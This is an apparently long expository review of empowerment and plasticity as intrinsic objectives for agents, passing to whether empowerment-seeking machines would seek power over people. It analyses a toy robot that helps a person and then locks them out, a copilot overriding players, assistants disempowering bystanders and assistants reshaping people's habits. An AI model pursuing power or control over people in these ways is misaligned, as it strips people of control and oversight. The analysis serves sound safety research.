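An agent that learns acts differently depending on what it has observed, so learning requires the world to influence the agent. Empowerment measures only how much the agent's actions can influence its later observations. Because it doesn't depend on which actions the agent actually takes, a robot that repeats one movement forever can have as much empowerment as one that adapts.

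In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, David Abel and colleagues define plasticity as how much an agent's observations influence its actions. They measure it in bits, the same unit used for empowerment, and speculate that a system is an agent only if it has some of both.

### Influence in each direction

Mutual information cannot separate the two directions, because it is symmetric. Suppose one person calls out the results of coin tosses and another repeats each one. The two voices share one bit per toss, and that figure is the same whoever leads. Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, takes account of the order:

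$$I(X_{1:n} \to Y_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_{1:i}; Y_i \mid Y_{1:i-1})$$

Here $X_{1:i}$ stands for the first $i$ symbols of the sequence $X$. Each term is the information that $X$ so far gives about the next $Y$, beyond what the earlier $Y$s gave. The information from the caller to the repeater is one bit per toss. It is zero in the other direction because nothing the repeater has said helps to predict the next toss.

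This formula compares two sequences of equal length from the very beginning. But an agent may change a great deal in its first week and hardly at all afterwards, so Abel and colleagues extended it to any window of observations, from step $a$ to step $b$, and any window of actions, from $c$ to $d$. Their generalised directed information is

$$I(O_{a:b} \to A_{c:d}) = \sum_{t=\max(a,c)}^{d} I(O_{a:m_t};\, A_t \mid O_{<a},\, A_{<t})$$

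where $O$ is an observation, $A$ an action and $m_t$ the smaller of $b$ and $t$. The terms after the bar, which are the observations before step $a$ and the actions before step $t$, remove the effect of earlier events. Without them, something that happened before the window and shaped both the observations and the actions could look like influence of one on the other.

Plasticity and empowerment are then

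$$\mathfrak{P} = \max_{e} I(O_{a:b} \to A_{c:d}), \qquad \mathfrak{E} = \max_{\lambda} I(A_{a:b} \to O_{c:d})$$

The first maximum is over a set of environments $e$ and the second is over a set of agents $\lambda$. With only one agent and one environment, neither maximum has any effect, and the second formula gives the agent's effective empowerment. An agent that always acts the same way or follows a fixed sequence of actions has zero plasticity in every environment.

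In this framework, an agent is a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action, and an environment is a rule that turns the history into probabilities for the next observation. Swapping the labels turns one into the other, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, for instance, the influence of Bob's bets on Alice's play is both Bob's empowerment and Alice's plasticity. The proof only exchanges names, so it adds no new fact about learning, but it means that methods for measuring one quantity can also measure the other.

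Abel and colleagues also prove a conservation law. Over the same two windows, the information that flows from actions to observations and the information that flows back add up to the mutual information between actions and observations, given what happened earlier. Every bit that agent and environment exchange therefore counts towards exactly one direction.

### A one-bit exchange

Suppose a coin toss turns a lamp red or green. An agent looks at the lamp and presses a red or green button, and the lamp then takes the colour of the button. The first colour is the observation $O_1$, the press is the action $A_1$, and the second colour is the observation $O_2$. Plasticity is $I(O_1; A_1)$, the information that the first colour gives about the press. Effective empowerment is $I(A_1; O_2 \mid O_1)$, the information that the press gives about the second colour when the first is already known.

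An agent that ignores the lamp and presses at random has a plasticity of $1 - 1 = 0$ bits, because seeing the lamp doesn't reduce the uncertainty about its press. Its effective empowerment is $1 - 0 = 1$ bit. An agent that copies the lamp has a plasticity of $1 - 0 = 1$ bit. Its effective empowerment is $0 - 0 = 0$ bits, because anyone who has seen the first colour already knows the second.

| Agent | Plasticity | Effective empowerment | Channel capacity |
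|---|---|---|---|
| Presses at random | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Copies the lamp | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Copies the lamp nine times in ten | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Always presses red | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The copying agent gets a zero even though its button works. According to the last column, if somebody reached over and pressed the other button, the lamp would show the other colour.

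### What the trade-off covers

The conservation law leads to the paper's best-known result, a limit on the sum of the two quantities:

$$\mathfrak{E} + \mathfrak{P} \leq \min\{N_O \log_2 |\mathcal{O}|,\; N_A \log_2 |\mathcal{A}|\}$$

$N_O$ and $N_A$ are the numbers of observations and actions in the windows, and $|\mathcal{O}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of different observations and actions available. The printed theorem uses $b-a$ and $d-c$ as the window lengths. Both windows include their endpoints, so these lengths are each one too low and would give a limit of zero for a single press. Counting the observations and actions in the windows instead gives the correct limit for the lamp, which is one bit.

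The theorem concerns one fixed agent in one fixed environment, so the empowerment it describes is effective empowerment. The theorem does not limit channel capacity. The copying agent has one bit of plasticity and one bit of channel capacity, and an agent that seeks states with many options does not lose any of those options by responding to what it observes there.

Even effective empowerment can increase without reducing plasticity. An agent that has always pressed red gains both if it starts copying the lamp nine times in ten, because it was below the limit. A second press raises the limit, so the agent can copy the lamp the first time and choose at random the second time, which gives it one bit each of plasticity and empowerment. The theorem applies only when both quantities cover the same windows, and Abel and colleagues point out that an agent could alternate between phases of high plasticity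 and high empowerment.

*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft, derives a similar limit for any channel that carries both evidence into the agent and influence out of it. If both have to pass through $b$ bits, their total cannot exceed $b$. The draft names three ways around this limit: widening the channel, giving each direction its own channel, or bringing the relevant part of the world inside the agent.

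A different kind of conflict does affect where an agent should go. Abel and colleagues describe a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, a coin toss sets the light and the lever has no effect. The lever's control over the light increases towards the other end. If the coin's bias slowly drifts, a mouse that stays where it controls the light never finds out, because an agent can't learn anything new from an observation it fully determines. But this conflict applies to each light separately, and a mouse that could see a second light from the controllable room would not have to choose between control and learning.

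### Responding without learning

Plasticity measures behaviour, and an agent can have it without learning or learn without having it. The agent that copies the lamp has as much plasticity as one press allows, but it has learned nothing, because it would copy the thousandth colour exactly as it copied the first.

An agent can also use its observations fully and still have no plasticity. In the earlier panel example, a coin toss decides which button turns the lamp red, and the buttons light up in their colours. An agent that always wants red must read the buttons to know which to press, so it has one bit of plasticity and no effective empowerment. If it instead wants red or green with equal probability, it still reads the buttons every time, but someone who knows only how they are lit can't predict which it will press. Its plasticity is then zero, and its effective empowerment is one bit. From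 the outside, it looks exactly like an agent that presses at random. The supposed exchange of learning for control comes entirely from the change in what the agent wants.

A further problem is that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because observations there add nothing to the record of past actions. In the workshop where each of four levers lights a different lamp, an agent could learn what all four levers do, change its behaviour accordingly, and still have zero plasticity. Taking the maximum over all 24 possible wirings also gives zero, because the definition treats each wiring as a separate environment. Plasticity becomes positive only if the analyst treats the wiring as a random draw within a single environment.

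For the deterministic case, Abel and colleagues suggest measuring how much observations influence the agent's internal state instead of its actions. This measure could count what the agent at the panel had read, but it would equally count random noise that an agent had memorised.

### A Bellman equation for plasticity

Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, made it possible to optimise plasticity directly, at least in small worlds. Their equation is the counterpart of the one in which Leibfried and colleagues combined reward and empowerment:

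$$V(s, a) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(a' \mid s, a, s')}{q(a' \mid s, a)} + \gamma V(s', a')\right]$$

The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$, where it chooses its next action $a'$. The numerator is the probability of $a'$ after the agent sees $s'$, and $q$ is its probability before. On average, the logarithm equals the information that the new state gives about the next action. As before, $\gamma$ discounts later amounts. Lucas and Precup prove that this equation also has a single solution, and that repeated calculation converges to it.

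They also prove that a policy without any randomness can attain the maximum. This makes the search easier, but the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of possible next states, so they use dynamic programming to reduce it further. Under such a policy, observations completely determine the agent's actions. The actions then add no information of their own, so effective empowerment is zero, as with the copying agent. In the first experiment, a world with two states and two actions, the policy settled at about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. The zero follows from the definitions and would appear in any world where the optimal policy is deterministic.

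In the second experiment, an agent steered along a five-lane road while a random wind pushed it left, right or not at all. Trying to steer off the edge had the lowest value, because the agent then stays in the outer lane whatever the wind does and has nothing to respond to. In the middle of the road, the wind can put it in any of three lanes.

The third experiment gave an agent rewarded for plasticity a choice between two rooms. In one, it could move as it liked. In the other, every action sent it to a random cell. The agent headed for the random room. An empowerment agent would choose the first room, since it would have no control in the random one. Neither agent would be choosing a room for what it could learn there. Once an agent knows that the cells are random, there is nothing more to find out, but its plasticity reward continues for as long as it reacts to each new cell. The reaction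 doesn't have to be sensible either, since turning left in red rooms and right in green ones earns the same reward as the reverse.

Lucas and Precup call this work preliminary. The method needs the exact probability of every transition, and they acknowledge that their objective doesn't fully match directed information, since policies with equal value could differ in plasticity. They leave combining the method with empowerment to future work.

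### Control over one's own knowledge

A different repair keeps the idea of control and turns it inwards. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, propose that an agent should seek control over its own knowledge. They treat that knowledge as a library $Z$, which might contain concepts, rules or small programs. The agent can apply a sequence of edits $\omega$, such as combining two programs or replacing several with a more abstract one, and obtain a new library $Z'$. Representational empowerment is the capacity of the channel from edits to libraries:

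$$\text{RepEmp}(Z) = \max_{p(\omega)} I(\omega; Z' \mid Z)$$

In Minecraft, for example, an agent that seeks ordinary empowerment might put all its effort into one fortress suited to the local forest, while one that seeks representational empowerment would collect building techniques it could recombine when it moved to a desert.

The formula is as precise as the 2005 definition once somebody has fixed the edits, the number of edits in a sequence and a rule for when two libraries count as different. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the result is sensitive to the edits and to the rule. In their only worked example, which compares libraries of programs for playing melodies, they estimate the number of different results by hand:

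| Library | Different results | Published value | Capacity from the same figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, down | 6 | 2.59 bits | 2.59 bits |
| Move, repeat | 18 | 4.17 bits | 4.17 bits |
| Neural generator, repeat | 21 | 3.64 bits | 4.17 bits |

They conclude that the second library is better than the third because many edits to the neural generator have unpredictable results. But the published figure of 3.64 bits for the third library assumes both that all 21 results are equally likely and that all 60 edits are, which can't both be true. Five of the generator's 20 settings have predictable results, and the other 15 all produce one of the same two styles at random. The agent can therefore distinguish six kinds of setting by their results. With three variants of "repeat", that makes 18 distinguishable outcomes, or 4.17 bits, the same as the second library. Unreliable edits don't reduce channel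 capacity, because the agent can avoid using them.

If an agent has $n$ ways to rename its concepts, the original formula gives it $\log_2 n$ bits, even though renaming doesn't change what it can do. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) therefore compare models by the goals an agent can achieve when it plans with them, so renaming adds zero bits. With a short list of edits and goals, they can calculate the capacity exactly.

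In a test of representational empowerment, 70 people had to discover causal rules among flasks. At each step, they chose which property of a flask to change and whether to see the effects in two, four or eight levels. Readings with more levels were noisier. Representational empowerment predicted how many levels people chose better than information gain or ordinary empowerment did, while ordinary empowerment best predicted which property they changed.

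In simulations with the same kind of task, the researchers scored how well agents recovered the causal rules in new tasks, with 1 being perfect. Agents that used representational empowerment to choose the resolution and ordinary empowerment to choose the experiment scored 0.70. The score fell to 0.43 when agents used information gain to choose the resolution, and to 0.12 when they used ordinary empowerment for both choices. Agents that used ordinary empowerment to choose the resolution always picked the finest one, because more levels mean more states to reach, however noisy they are.

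In a third experiment, a language model invented new concepts for agents in two kinds of grid world. Exact calculation was impossible there, so the researchers scored each concept by how many additional practice goals it let the agent achieve, minus a penalty for keeping it. They state that this score is "not a numerical estimate of channel capacity". In one of the worlds, agents that selected concepts this way succeeded in 47% of new tasks, compared with 3% for agents that kept every reliable concept. This result supports choosing concepts by the goals they help achieve, but it supports the formula only indirectly. On one task, which required placing two pairs of objects side by side, every method succeeded less than 15% of the time. None of the practice goals had involved a relation between objects, so a concept such as "next to" could not receive credit.

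Representational empowerment can thus be computed when someone supplies a list of goals, but empowerment was meant to make such lists unnecessary. Without a list, it rewards an agent for being able to rewrite its knowledge in many ways, whether or not the changes are useful. The formula as Zhou and colleagues first wrote it also doesn't include observations. An agent could have a library that is easy to revise and never revise it in response to evidence.

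### Whether empowerment needs a second term

Closed-loop empowerment gives an agent a reason to respond to observations, but only to those that improve its control. The agent at the panel, for example, has to read the buttons to control the lamp. According to *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026), the representations an agent learns through empowerment capture the features of a fully observable world that are relevant to control and discard the rest. A delivery robot trained this way might ignore traffic lights, because their colour doesn't affect where its wheels can take it. It would then be unprepared for a task that required crossing on green.

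Csaky constructs cases where the gap between control and knowledge is arbitrarily large. An agent might choose between a panel of eight working switches, which offers eight bits of control, and a closed box whose contents it could discover but not change. If it seeks only empowerment, it plays with the switches and never opens the box. These artificial worlds don't show how often the problem arises, but they rule out any general guarantee that an agent with more control will know more.

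An agent that must learn therefore needs a second term in its objective, unless a task or a designer provides the right experience. Plasticity is a poor choice for that term. By the conservation law, effective empowerment and plasticity add up to the total information exchanged, so with equal weights the first three agents in the lamp example would all score one bit. With unequal weights, the best agent for a single press would be either the one that copies or the one that presses at random. A designer could instead set a minimum for each quantity, but the agent could still meet the plasticity minimum by reacting to noise.

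The second term should reward an agent for improving its predictions. Information gain does this when the agent can estimate it properly, and adding it to empowerment generally helped in Mantiuk and colleagues' experiments. With this term, the agent would have a reason to open the box, but it would stop being rewarded for watching a coin once it knew the coin was fair.

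## Would an agent that seeks empowerment seek power over people?

Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005 with three examples, two of which involve influence over others. A chimpanzee gains status by ranking above other chimpanzees, and money gives a person options because other people will do things in exchange for it. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, recall a later example from the same researchers, becoming the leader of a gang, who has options because the members obey. Klyubin and colleagues did not offer these examples as warnings, but the formula for empowerment counts influence over people in the same way as influence over things.

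### A locked door

Suppose a robot and a person share a room with two lamps, and each of them perceives only the lamps. A panel has four buttons, one for each pattern of on and off, and the last press counts. Each of them is equally likely to press last, and each presses a button at random as far as the other can tell. The lamps then show the robot's chosen pattern with a probability of ½ + ½ × ¼ = 5/8, and each of the other three patterns with a probability of 1/8. By symmetry, the best distribution uses all four buttons equally often, so the robot's empowerment is

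$$\mathfrak{E} = 2 + \tfrac{5}{8}\log_2\tfrac{5}{8} + 3 \times \tfrac{1}{8}\log_2\tfrac{1}{8} \approx 0.45 \text{ bits}$$

The robot and the person start with the same empowerment. If the robot locks the door while the person is outside, nobody can overrule the robot, so its empowerment rises to 2 bits and the person's falls to zero.

They could instead put up a partition that leaves each with the controls for one lamp. Each would then have 1 bit of empowerment, more than in the open room, but the robot would have even more if it locked the door.

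The robot's preference changes if it needs help. Suppose four more lamps are under a heavy cover that takes two to lift, and each side of the partition has the controls for two of these lamps. Once the robot and the person lift the cover together, each controls three lamps.

| Arrangement | Robot | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Open door, shared panel | 0.45 bits | 0.45 bits |
| Robot locks the person out | 2 bits | 0 bits |
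| Partition, one lamp each | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Partition, cover lifted, three lamps each | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Cover lifted, then the person locked out and the partition removed | 6 bits | 0 bits |

Cooperation raises both values when it gives each agent something of its own to control. But the robot prefers cooperation to locking the door only if the person's help adds more than the lock would. The last row shows that this cooperation is fragile, because a robot that plans far enough ahead will help to lift the cover and then lock the person out, unless it still needs the person or cannot work the lock.

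The robot would shut the person out because random presses are noise in its channel, not out of hostility, and it would do the same to a cat that walked over the buttons. The person's obedience would also remove the noise, and a helper who reliably does what the robot signals adds to its empowerment as an extra arm would. An agent that seeks only its own empowerment therefore has a reason to seek power over people whenever they limit its control or could extend it.

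### Power as a means and power as the aim

The power-seeking theorem applies to agents with other goals, which can also have a reason to lock the door. Suppose the robot's only task is to have both lamps on at noon. It succeeds five times in eight with the door open and every time with the door locked. But if the person reliably promises to leave the lamps alone until noon, locking the door doesn't improve the robot's chances, and after noon the robot has no use for the lock. The person would have to give up the lamps for good to satisfy a robot that seeks empowerment for its own sake, and even then the robot would gain from any other lamp it could take over.

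Machines that seek power as a means need different safeguards from those that have empowerment as their objective. A designer can weaken a machine's reason to seek power as a means by giving it a task that ends, or by supplying what the task requires. Neither helps when the objective is empowerment itself, measured in bits, because more bits always score higher. The designer can instead change that objective by removing the empowerment term, capping it or measuring it over fewer variables. Removing the term doesn't stop a machine from locking doors because that helps with its task. A penalty for locking doors works on both kinds of machine if it exceeds what they gain, but a robot might still do something the designer didn't anticipate, such as block a corridor.

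"All else being equal" limits empowerment to breaking ties, but this safeguard wouldn't always stop the robot from locking the door. Suppose its task is to water the plants in the room, which grow equally well whether or not the door is locked. The two states then tie, so the robot chooses the one that gives it more empowerment and locks the door.

The clause protects the person only if "all else" includes what the lock does to the person. Every state in which the robot harms someone would need a lower task value than the otherwise similar state in which it doesn't, and the gap would have to be larger than the difference the robot ignores. Task value would also need strict priority over empowerment. Suppose the designer instead subtracts one point for locking the person out and adds empowerment with weight $\beta$. In the open room, locking the person out is worth $1.55\beta$, so the robot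 leaves the door open at $\beta = 0.5$ and locks it at $\beta = 1$. Once the cover is off, locking the person out is worth $3\beta$, and the robot does it even at $\beta = 0.5$. A weight that is safe in one situation can be unsafe in another, because the number of bits at stake has no fixed limit.

A designer would have to list the ways the machine can harm people before writing down such a task value, and empowerment was supposed to make that kind of work unnecessary.

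### Replacing the three laws of robotics

Salge and Polani propose putting the person into the objective. They start from the three laws that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov published in 1942, under which a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani agree with the intention but see no way to program it in words. Lawyers argue about what counts as harm, and a robot perceives the world so differently from a person that the two may not mean the same thing by it. They therefore want to capture the aims of the laws with three channel capacities:

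| Aim | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the person | The person's actions | The person's senses |
| Respond to the person | The person's actions | The robot's sensors |
| Preserve the robot | The robot's actions | The robot's sensors |

A robot reduces the first capacity if it breaks someone's leg or parks in a doorway. A robot can also use the measure to determine when it should act. Stopping every motor, as the usual safety switch does, is the wrong response if the robot is doing something vital.

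They cite some evidence that people benefit from this kind of control. The psychologist Martin Seligman argued that people suffer when their actions have random results or none. Trendafilov and Murray-Smith found that people in a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was higher.

Salge and Polani want a robot to use these measures mainly to choose between actions that serve its mission equally well, and they say they are not giving a complete account of ethical behaviour. In the locked-door example, considering human empowerment breaks the tie in the person's favour.

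The second capacity is a weak substitute for obedience because it measures how much a person's orders affect a robot, not whether the robot does what they asked. If the possible orders are "left" and "right", a robot that always obeys gives the person one bit of influence over it, and so does a robot that always does the opposite. A reader of Jacob Cannell's forum essay on human empowerment imagined an extreme case in which a machine encrypts everything a person types and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person would have enormous influence over what happens but no ability to choose it.

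### Assistance via Empowerment

In an early test of the idea with real users, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The first term covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and $c$ is the weight on the human's empowerment. AvE, short for "assistance via empowerment", was meant to help people without guessing what they want, since an assistant that guesses wrong can do damage.

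They first used a grid where blocks hemmed in a simulated person who was too weak to move them. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. For comparison, another assistant inferred the goal from the person's movements. The table gives the results when the person started in the centre with a block on each side, over 100 trials:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
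|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all cells | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When goal inference failed, the assistant had put a block on top of the true goal, and the person waited beside it and gave no further clues. An assistant that increases the person's empowerment would have moved the block, because it was in the way. This assistant was slower, however, and Du and colleagues conclude that inferring the goal is better when the possible goals are few and known.

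Their second test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's commands but could not see the landing site. Calculating empowerment would have taken too long, so the researchers simulated ten random sequences of actions from each state and used the variance of the lander's final positions instead.

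Twenty people each played 50 rounds with a copilot trained on this bonus and 50 with one trained without it. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without. On a seven-point scale, they agreed more strongly that the copilot trained with the bonus had made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55). They also rated their own control higher with that copilot (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

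The weight $c$ was 0.001 in this study. When the researchers set it too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered instead of landing. The bonus favored hovering because a lander in the air can still reach many places, while one on the ground has finished its flight. The bonus also measured where the lander could go regardless of who was flying it, so ignoring the player did not reduce the copilot's bonus.

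For this reason the experiment is better evidence for a stabilising copilot than for human empowerment. The players landed more often because the lander was slower and steadier, and the copilot took over some of their control of the side thrusters. The choice of weight also depended on knowledge of the task, because the researchers tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and kept the one that led to the most landings. Nobody could tune an assistant this way without knowing what its user wanted.

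### Cannell's argument

Cannell, who writes about artificial intelligence on the forum LessWrong, thinks that setting the weight correctly would prevent the hovering. He also makes a much larger claim, that a very capable machine pursuing human empowerment could serve people's long-term values without knowing what those values are. He restates the argument in the comments on *Reaction to "Empowerment is (almost) All We Need"*, a forum post responding to his essay.

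Suppose a person's preferences over possible futures have the form

$$\sum_t r^t\, u(W_t)$$

where $W_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $u$ is how much the person values that state, and $r$ discounts later times, as $\gamma$ did for rewards. When $r$ is close to 1, the best plan for nearly any $u$ begins with gaining as much power over the future as possible, because almost every aim is easier to achieve with more power. A machine that maximises people's empowerment is therefore carrying out the first part of their best plan, whatever they turn out to value. Cannell accepts that the match is perfect only as $r$ approaches 1. He would have the machine learn people's short-term wishes separately, and he expects this to be the easier part.

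The argument has an advantage over learning values directly. Human values are hard to describe and may change, so an error in a machine's model of them could grow over time. But the argument relies on a stronger convergence than the power-seeking theorem proves, since the theorem allows exceptions.

In the limit where the match is perfect, an agent can follow a plan that empowerment describes well and still never get anything it wants. Suppose someone's savings grow by 5% a year and their enjoyment is proportional to what they spend. With $r = 0.9$, waiting a year multiplies the value of spending by 0.945, so they should spend now. With $r = 0.97$, waiting a year multiplies it by about 1.02, so they should always wait another year. If there is no final year, they never buy anything.

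Most of the criticism concerns the things people want for their own sake, such as friendship, beauty and fun. Cannell replies that many of these are partly forms of empowerment. He argues that games are fun because players gain control, and that friends and status help people influence the future. One of his critics answers that a useful stand-in for a value can diverge from it under strong optimisation. If a system of automatic contracts gave people more options than trust does, a machine that maximised their empowerment would have a reason to replace trust with contracts. The critic would consider this a loss even if it left everybody more powerful. Cannell's reply gives the machine a reason to keep friendship only while it is useful.

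People also give up options on purpose, as when they marry, make promises, or lock away things they don't trust themselves with. Cannell argues that most apparent sacrifices exchange one kind of power for another, as when someone spends money on an evening with friends and gains social influence. He concedes that an expensive meal eaten alone does sacrifice future options, and would leave such cases to the model of short-term wishes. This is less convincing for promises, which can restrict people for decades. He also grants that the convergence fails for someone who wants to die, a case that matters in practice because several countries permit euthanasia.

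Another worry is that the assistant could raise the score by changing the person. Channel capacity ignores a person's habits, so changing them brings no direct gain. But an assistant that adds up someone's empowerment over many years gains if that person comes to prefer saving to spending. Effective empowerment, which depends on those habits, gives the assistant a more immediate reason to change them. Someone who orders tea nine times in ten and coffee otherwise exerts 0.47 bits of influence over the drink. Someone who decides by tossing a coin exerts 1 bit, so the assistant could gain 0.53 bits by making the tea drinker indifferent between the two.

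Cannell answers that a machine cannot measure a person's future empowerment without recognising the same person in the future, so it has to preserve their identity. He sees no reason for it to alter anyone's long-term goals, although it might have reason to make people more patient. But a test of identity protects only the features it checks, and greater patience is itself a large change. In the savings example, raising $r$ from 0.9 to 0.97 turns someone who enjoys their money into someone who never spends it.

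How far ahead the machine measures empowerment also matters. In an experiment by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, an assistant tried to maximise the number of choices open to another agent. With a short horizon, it blocked the other agent's way into a tunnel that led to a large reward, because the tunnel itself offered few choices. With a longer horizon, it got out of the way. But if the horizon is too long, the machine may never use the power it has gathered.

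Cannell suggests that the machine maximise people's empowerment at a fixed date, such as 2048, so that it has no reason to oppose how they use their power in 2049. This solves the problem of endless saving, as the critic who raised it agreed. But until 2048 the machine has a reason to oppose any use of power that would leave people with less of it on that date, and afterwards the objective gives it no reason either to help them or to leave them alone. Cannell would replace the single date with a schedule learned from how people themselves weigh the present against the future, so the machine would still have to learn an important part of human values.

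### When there is more than one person

The arguments so far concern a machine and one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* examines what happens to bystanders. Its test worlds are five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes, where a user and a bystander each walk towards their own goals. An assistant learns either to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps or to infer the user's goal and help with it, and neither objective includes the bystander.

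The paper measures the bystander's effective empowerment over a whole episode, written $J_B$, and compares the trained assistant $\pi_A$ with one that acts at random, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

The assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is greater than zero. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and counted how often this happened:

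| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any drop, however small. If the researchers applied it strictly, an assistant that helped and harmed the bystander equally often would score about 50%, so most of these figures do not show a general tendency to do harm. The 96% figure does, and so do the episodes the researchers examined in detail. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing the bystander would have done nothing for the user.

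The low figure of 27% is surprising, since an assistant that can freeze people has more ways to disempower them. The researchers suspect that the cause is the way the user's empowerment is estimated. The bystander is always modelled as moving at random, so the assistant can't foresee any benefit from freezing them. If the researchers are right, the figure reflects this simplification, and an assistant with a better model might freeze people more often, just as the robot with the lamps locked the door because the person's behaviour was random.

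One remedy is to include the bystander in the objective. In a preliminary test on 110 layouts, the researchers trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. With the sum, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 and did not change significantly in the others, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The researchers know of no correct way to weight the two people, and the method also requires the assistant to know which actions every bystander can take.

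A sum also doesn't show how empowerment is divided between people. If two people take the places of the robot and the person in the lamp example, locking one of them out gives a total of 2 + 0 = 2 bits, and the partition gives 1 + 1 = 2 bits. An assistant that maximises the sum therefore has no reason to prefer the partition, and with the cover off, it is also indifferent between 6 + 0 and 3 + 3. It prefers locking somebody out to the open room, where the total is only 0.90 bits. Maximising the smaller of the two values would favour the partition, but it would also let one person with very few options determine everything the assistant does.

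When there are many people, Cannell suggests empowering everything that behaves like an agent, weighted by the evidence that it is one. This avoids having to list who counts. But companies and software agents also fit this description, and a machine that followed the rule might give them more control and leave people with less.

### A diversity of possible states

The post that answers Cannell's essay raises the concern that a machine devoted to human empowerment would paralyse people to preserve their options, or forbid choices that look like a waste, such as withdrawing to live in the mountains. It argues that if people are going to build a machine that maximises something, the least harmful target is the diversity of the universe's states over its whole past and future.

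Diversity here means difference in kind. A cat is closer to a dog than to a chair, so a world with a cat and a chair is more diverse than one with a cat and a dog. According to the post, a machine that looked far enough ahead would have to protect ecosystems, because they produce forms that take time to develop and that nothing else can produce. The scheme still includes giving power to others, but as a less fundamental layer, and more fundamental layers take priority in a conflict. The author also expects the machine to tolerate choices that seem poor, because it could never rule out that somebody's retreat to the mountains, for example, would eventually enrich the world.

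*Reaction to "Empowerment is (almost) All We Need"* gives no formula, but a simple count can test its idea against the objections to human empowerment. Suppose a town has ten ways of life and five diseases, each of which gives its patients a distinct kind of existence. That makes 15 kinds of state, or 3.91 bits if all are equally common. Curing the diseases leaves ten kinds, or 3.32 bits, so the cure would lower the score of a machine that maximised diversity. The machine could still favour the cure if healthy people later created more variety, but only for the sake of that variety. Like Cannell's objective, this one leaves out what people want for its own sake.

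The proposal does better with people who give up options, but only if their choice is unusual. The first hermit in the mountains adds a way of life, but the machine might prefer the thousandth to live somewhere else, because one more hermit adds almost nothing. The machine also has at least as strong a reason to change people, since it can raise the score by making them less alike. The author worries about machines that alter people to fit a model of their wishes, but a diversity target doesn't rule out such changes.

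Taking the whole timeline into account removes the arbitrary date, but nobody could calculate the resulting quantity. Any real machine would have to stop its forecast somewhere, so someone would still have to choose a horizon. Someone would also have to decide how different a cat is from a chair, just as the designer of an empowered agent has to decide what its sensor registers.

In the discussion below the post, its author says that a concern for diversity would be essentially the same as a concern for all agents everywhere. But the two can conflict. Human empowerment at least gives the machine a reason to leave each person some control. Under the diversity proposal, the machine would have reason to protect a person's control only as far as it makes the universe more varied.

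## Would interestingness be a better objective?

An agent that seeks only empowerment has no reason to leave a place where it has a lot of control, even after it has learned everything there. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposes a different objective, interestingness, which rewards an agent for discovering regularities it did not know. Recent research also uses the word for what people would find interesting, as judged by a language model.

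### A switch with 16 settings

Suppose an agent finds a switch with 16 settings, each of which lights a different lamp. It can light any of the lamps, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and remains 4 bits after a thousand turns. A workshop with four levers offers only 2 bits, so an agent that seeks empowerment stays with the switch.

An agent rewarded for compression progress would leave the switch once it had learned the wiring. Before then, it needs 4 bits to record which lamp came on after each turn, or 400 bits for 100 turns. Once it notices that each setting always lights the same lamp, it can write down the wiring and work out every reading from the record of its own actions. There are 16! (about 21 trillion) ways to connect the settings to the lamps, so writing down the right one takes about 44 bits, which saves about 356 bits. Further turns don't improve the compression,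 so the agent's reward from the switch falls to zero.

Belikov describes this kind of fixation in his research agenda of September 2026. He writes that an agent driven by empowerment might become obsessed with a switch that has many settings, because it is easy to control and responds at once. He compares this with how computer games can hook people. Communication can have the same effect. If one agent can send any of 16 messages and another always gives a different, predictable answer to each, the sender has 4 bits of control over what it hears next, although the two of them achieve nothing.

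Belikov thinks that all rewards based on information have this problem, and that a designer probably cannot solve it inside the agent. He would change the environment instead. Every action would use energy, and an agent that ran low would lose precise control of its movements, so its empowerment would fall unless it left the switch to recharge. He proposes this as a future experiment. It may not achieve much, since the agent could return to the switch after each recharge. He also suggests that other agents could disturb this routine, but notes that they might divide the toys among themselves and leave each other alone.

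For this switch, Belikov's claim about all information-based rewards is too strong, because compression progress ends when the agent understands the wiring.

### Bits saved on the same history

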